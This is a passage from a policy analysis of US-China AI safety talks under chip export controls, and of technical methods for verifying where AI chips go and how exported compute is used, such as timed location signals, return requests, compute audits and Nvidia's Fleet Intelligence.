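Export controls already complicate this work. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main research institutes, on the Entity List. The Asia Society thinks the listing would make it awkward for the academy to take part in official talks. Chinese researchers also argue that they cannot judge a model's safety without access to it, which in Washington can sound like a request for the technology the controls are meant to protect.

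### Have new controls stopped the talks?

If chip controls made talks impossible, Beijing should have broken off contact after the main American measures. The table shows what happened instead.

| American measure | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip thresholds | The leaders agreed to hold AI talks four weeks later |
| December 2024 to April 2025: memory controls, Diffusion Rule and H20 ban | No official AI talks, but the American administration changed |
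| September 2025: Affiliates Rule | The leaders met a month later and both sides suspended controls |
| May 2026: guidance on Chinese companies abroad | The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in September |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | The leaders met within days, but the session planned for 27 November is unconfirmed |

The Shenzhen meeting is the clearest case. The remote-access rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and two Chinese ministries had already condemned it. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport in person, his first such welcome for a foreign leader, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips. The AI agenda Bessent had described on 10 November also left them out. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports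 that the agenda covered methods for testing models before release, human judgment and incident alerts.

However, the same people negotiate on AI and trade. China's commerce ministry says the September session took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and He also handle tariffs and minerals, so either can easily raise chips in the next meeting, or hold up progress on AI until there is progress on trade. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also attended the Beijing and Washington summits. According to Fudan University, he joined the president's plane in May at a refuelling stop in Alaska, after the White House had left him off its first list of business leaders.

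### When controls became part of a bargain

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. Ten days later China announced its broad controls on rare earths. Negotiators then met in Kuala Lumpur, where China's trade negotiator Li Chenggang confirmed that they had discussed export controls (Việt Báo's *Trung Quốc và Mỹ đạt đồng thuận sơ bộ về thuế quan*). After Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and Beijing suspended its October controls.

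This was a direct exchange over trade and minerals, and it shows that Beijing can also use controls as leverage. But neither government is known to have offered anything on AI safety in return for a change in export controls.

The H200 decision of December 2025 is weaker evidence of a bargain. Trump and Xi had spoken by telephone on 24 November, and their trade negotiators held a video call in early December, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). When Trump announced the sales a few days later, he said that he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively. No public evidence shows what China gave in return, and China later held back most of the chips. Nvidia's lobbying explains the decision at least as well as a bargain does.

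Talks have also delayed controls. When reporters asked Trump on 16 November about the disagreement in his administration over chips, he said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". American media reported that he had put off tougher limits. The long gap in additions to the Entity List after October 2025 largely coincides with the trade truce. Trump's wish for good relations with Xi seems to have delayed controls more than existing controls have hindered the talks.

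### Leverage or distrust

Supporters of strict controls can see them as leverage. Anthropic, for example, expects Beijing to engage more productively when China is well behind in AI. If this is right, China should show more interest in talks after Washington tightens its rules, offer something on AI safety in exchange for looser rules, and offer less when Washington relaxes the rules without getting anything in return.

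The *China Daily* takes the opposite view. Its editorial before the Shenzhen summit, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), called it contradictory for the United States to promote AI cooperation while limiting high-tech exports to China. If controls destroy trust, Beijing can be expected to cancel or postpone meetings after new rules, avoid sharing technical information and resist commitments that could slow its developers.

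The record fits neither view well. Meetings continued after new controls, which counts against the strong form of the argument about trust. But there is no known case of China making concessions on AI safety to get chips, and the argument about leverage depends most on such evidence. The new dialogue also began after Washington had loosened its rules on H200 sales. That sequence fits the argument about trust better, although Trump's general effort to improve relations could explain both the dialogue and the looser rules.

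A milder version of the argument about trust is that controls allow the meetings to continue but keep them from achieving much. The meetings have certainly achieved little, but the Asia Society offers a different explanation. It argues that neither country has an institution that can carry out a detailed agreement. If so, ending the chip controls would not produce a working incident channel. Chris McGuire, who supports the controls, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He believes China is near enough to the United States to think it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

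Both governments may want the talks for reasons unrelated to chips. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that meetings give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing presumably learns something too. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing sees its relationship with Trump as the best way to prevent further controls (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). If she is right, more controls could make China keener to keep talking without making it more willing to accept limits on its AI.

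The missing November AI session could help decide between these views. Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* reports that officials from both countries discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, so China did not suspend all its talks over the remote-access rule. If Beijing postponed only the AI session, that would suggest the rule did some damage. The session could also have been postponed until Miami for scheduling reasons.

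Beijing's language has since sharpened. On 1 December the commerce ministry cited the remote-access rule as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI and urged Washington to stop imposing restrictions, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. Three days later the foreign ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain". News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) adds that China has proposed export controls on AI tools that can hack and are trained with sensitive data. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the two sides will soon have to bargain again.

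Trump may have less to offer by then. He told Fox News in November that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If the defence bill passes in its current form, he could not allow those sales for at least 18 months, whatever China offered on AI safety.

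## What rivals can share and check without trusting each other

Opponents of AI cooperation with China argue that it would leak valuable knowledge and that neither side could check whether the other kept its word. These dangers are more serious for some subjects than for others. Two governments can define an AI incident without revealing anything about their models, but to enforce a limit on training, each would have to learn a good deal about what happens in the other's data centres.

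### Which research would leak

American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the leading foreign partner of American researchers in the field. They suggest that a government considering joint research with a rival should ask four questions:

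1. Would the work make the world's most advanced AI more capable?
2. Would it help the rival more than it helps us?
3. Would it reveal other secrets, such as weak points in the country's computer networks?
4. Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software?

By these tests, rivals can cooperate most easily on research into verification methods and on shared protocols. Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents or for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little, although governments sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies.

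Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research could also train a harmful model. Joint work on evaluations is also riskier, because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use the same techniques, such as telling models to "think step by step", to improve their products. But some evaluations are fairly safe to share, such as tests for false or biased answers.

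Suppose American and Chinese researchers want to develop a way to prove how much compute a developer used in a training run. Measuring the run does not make the model better, so the project passes the first test. It can also pass the second if each side learns only a figure both have agreed to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

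The third test is harder to meet because researchers who design a meter inside a chip need to know how the chip works, and inspectors who visit a data centre may see how its owner protects it. A device outside the chip that works with any hardware would reveal less. The fourth danger is that one side secretly designs the device so that it can report false totals later. The researchers could reduce this risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

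The project therefore looks acceptable if the researchers work in the open and keep the meter outside the chip. But using such a method in a real data centre would reveal more than developing it, so a government could reasonably support the research and still refuse inspections.

### Checking chips after export

The United States already needs ways to check what happens to the chips it exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place within about a year. The ratings in the table are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, not test results.

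| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | In use already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signals | Location | High | No |
| Random return requests | Location | High | No |
| On-site inspections | Location | High | Yes |
| Live video tours | Location | Medium | Similar methods are |
| Ownership checks | End user | Medium | Yes |
| Audits of rented compute | End use | Medium | No |
| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | End use | Low | Similar methods are |

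A server at a known place can locate a chip by sending it a coded question and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken sets a maximum distance between them. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometres away and light would need more than 12 milliseconds to get there and back. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

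A slow reply proves much less, because an owner can delay signals on purpose. An owner could also use unusually fast cables to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take control of one of the servers. The method also cannot find chips in transit or in a warehouse. But it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have already built a simple version for the H100.

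Random return requests would catch chips that never go online. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office. If a tenth of the owner's chips were missing, the chance that 30 requests would select none of the missing ones is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If only one in a hundred were missing, BIS would need about 300 requests to be as confident.

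Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the disruption should be small. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a replica or a swapped serial number. Inspectors face similar tricks. In the Super Micro case, which also involved dummy servers, prosecutors allege that a defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm.

In an ownership check, the exporter collects the names of the buyer's owners, directors and parent companies before the sale and compares them with official lists, including the Entity List. A clean result shows that the exporter found no link to a restricted organisation, but not who will have the chips a year later. A well-hidden shell company can pass, especially if the exporter's database is out of date. Exporters bear most of the cost. They already make simpler checks and can buy software for more thorough ones now.

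To check end use, an auditor can examine a cloud company's bills and usage records and work out how much compute each customer used:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

Cloud providers already keep records that show how much computing each customer did. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed carry out about 10²⁴ operations. The records don't show what the computing was for, and a customer can hide a large project by splitting it between several providers, unless the providers share information as banks do to detect fraud. The records are also commercially sensitive, and a dishonest provider could falsify them.

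These audits could show that a data centre had exceeded the November 2026 limit on renting compute to Chinese companies, but not whether a customer had used the chips for exempt recommender systems or for a language model.

Software can recognise types of work from a data centre's power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a system that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. Recommender systems also need training, so recognising training would not show whether the exemption applied.

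### Nvidia's tracking software and the back-door dispute

Nvidia's own system for verifying location is Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs this open-source program, which reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the program can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

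Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will make smaller foreign cloud companies use the program and will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The program covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not announced penalties.

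Such features have worried Beijing since the summer of 2025, when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "tracking and positioning" in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The regulators said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that the company's chips "do not and should not" have such features. Nvidia also urged American politicians not to require them, calling them a gift to hackers.

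Nvidia's position has since moved closer to that of the American politicians who want chip tracking. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Chip Security Act, says the company told him privately that it could meet the bill's location requirements (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)).

"Back door" usually means hidden access, which poorly describes Fleet Intelligence because the customer installs the program and can read its code. Nvidia also says the program only reads data and cannot change how a chip works. Beijing has better grounds for fearing remote shutdown. Ansari describes American proposals for chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence. Under one proposal, a chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance if the licence expired. Whoever issues the licences could disable data centres in another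 country. Ansari considers this objection political, so better engineering would not remove it. Allies might object too, after Washington cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

China would probably find it easier to accept location checks if the United States gave up the power to disable chips. The United States would lose some leverage, but it could still check locations using timed signals, which work without that power.

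### When both sides must open their data centres

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could use export controls to test methods that an international agreement might need later. A signal that lets BIS confirm a chip is in Malaysia could also let an international inspector confirm that a chip is still in the country that declared it. Records of rented compute could support limits on training as well as on rentals to Chinese companies.

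BIS can block further sales to a foreign company that will not cooperate. Under a mutual agreement, neither side would have that power, and American companies would have to accept the same checks as Chinese ones. Some checks would need to change. Random return requests, for example, would send America's best chips to Chinese consulates and give Beijing the hardware that Washington denies it, so the two governments would need a neutral place to examine the chips.

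Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail as violations require less compute. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

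Whether that is good enough depends on the limit in the agreement. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned Diffusion Rule. They would reach 10²⁴, the threshold Trager and colleagues suggested, in about three days. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would need sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence as well as satellites.

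Much of the work of locating AI chips would remain after searching public records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the data centres housing only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, and governments could find more.

Developers would also want to keep their models secret from inspectors. Under one proposal, a developer would save copies of its model during training and give inspectors a short code calculated from each copy. The codes do not reveal the model, but if the developer later altered a saved copy, it would no longer match its code. Inspectors could then choose a section of the training and repeat it on a computer both sides trust, to check that training from one saved copy produces the next. Ansari reports that these methods are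 not yet provably secure or ready for the largest training runs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world, rather than monitoring each chip. The method does not depend on processors that both sides trust. It provides raw evidence about how the owner used the computing power, but inspectors would need other methods to establish whether that use broke the agreement.

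Chinese-made chips, which supplied about a third of China's compute in ChinaTalk's April estimate, also make verification harder. Timed signals depend on secret keys inside the chips, and Washington would have little reason to trust Huawei's keys. Beijing has already voiced suspicions about Nvidia's chips. Cameras, power meters and network sensors outside the chips would work with any brand, but both sides would have to trust the equipment. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories to count new chips.

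### What engineers have yet to prove

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods for how ready they are and how well they suit a treaty. Physical inspections and power monitoring suit a treaty and are available now. The United States and China could use them to confirm the size of each other's declared data centres. Meters built into chips, proofs of training and hardware off-switches would also suit a treaty, but all need more research. The least developed idea, which nobody has prototyped, would require digital approval from several governments before a large training run could start. These ratings rest on published research, so secret work by chip companies or governments may be further ahead.

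Ansari cites estimates that the new hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that installing it in enough data centres would take another four years. If work began now, the hardware would be in wide use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require it most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this concentration could end as early as 2032 or last until about 2036.

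A government could also tamper with its own chips. Altering thousands of them one at a time would be impractical, so Ansari argues that inspectors need to be able to detect tampering more than they need chips that nobody can open. A flaw added in the design or at the factory would be more dangerous, because it would affect every chip and might leave no sign of tampering.

Developers may also learn to train large models across many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is 75 times that size, so the method is still far from being able to train the largest models. If it becomes able to, a developer could split a forbidden training run among data centres too small for satellites to find.
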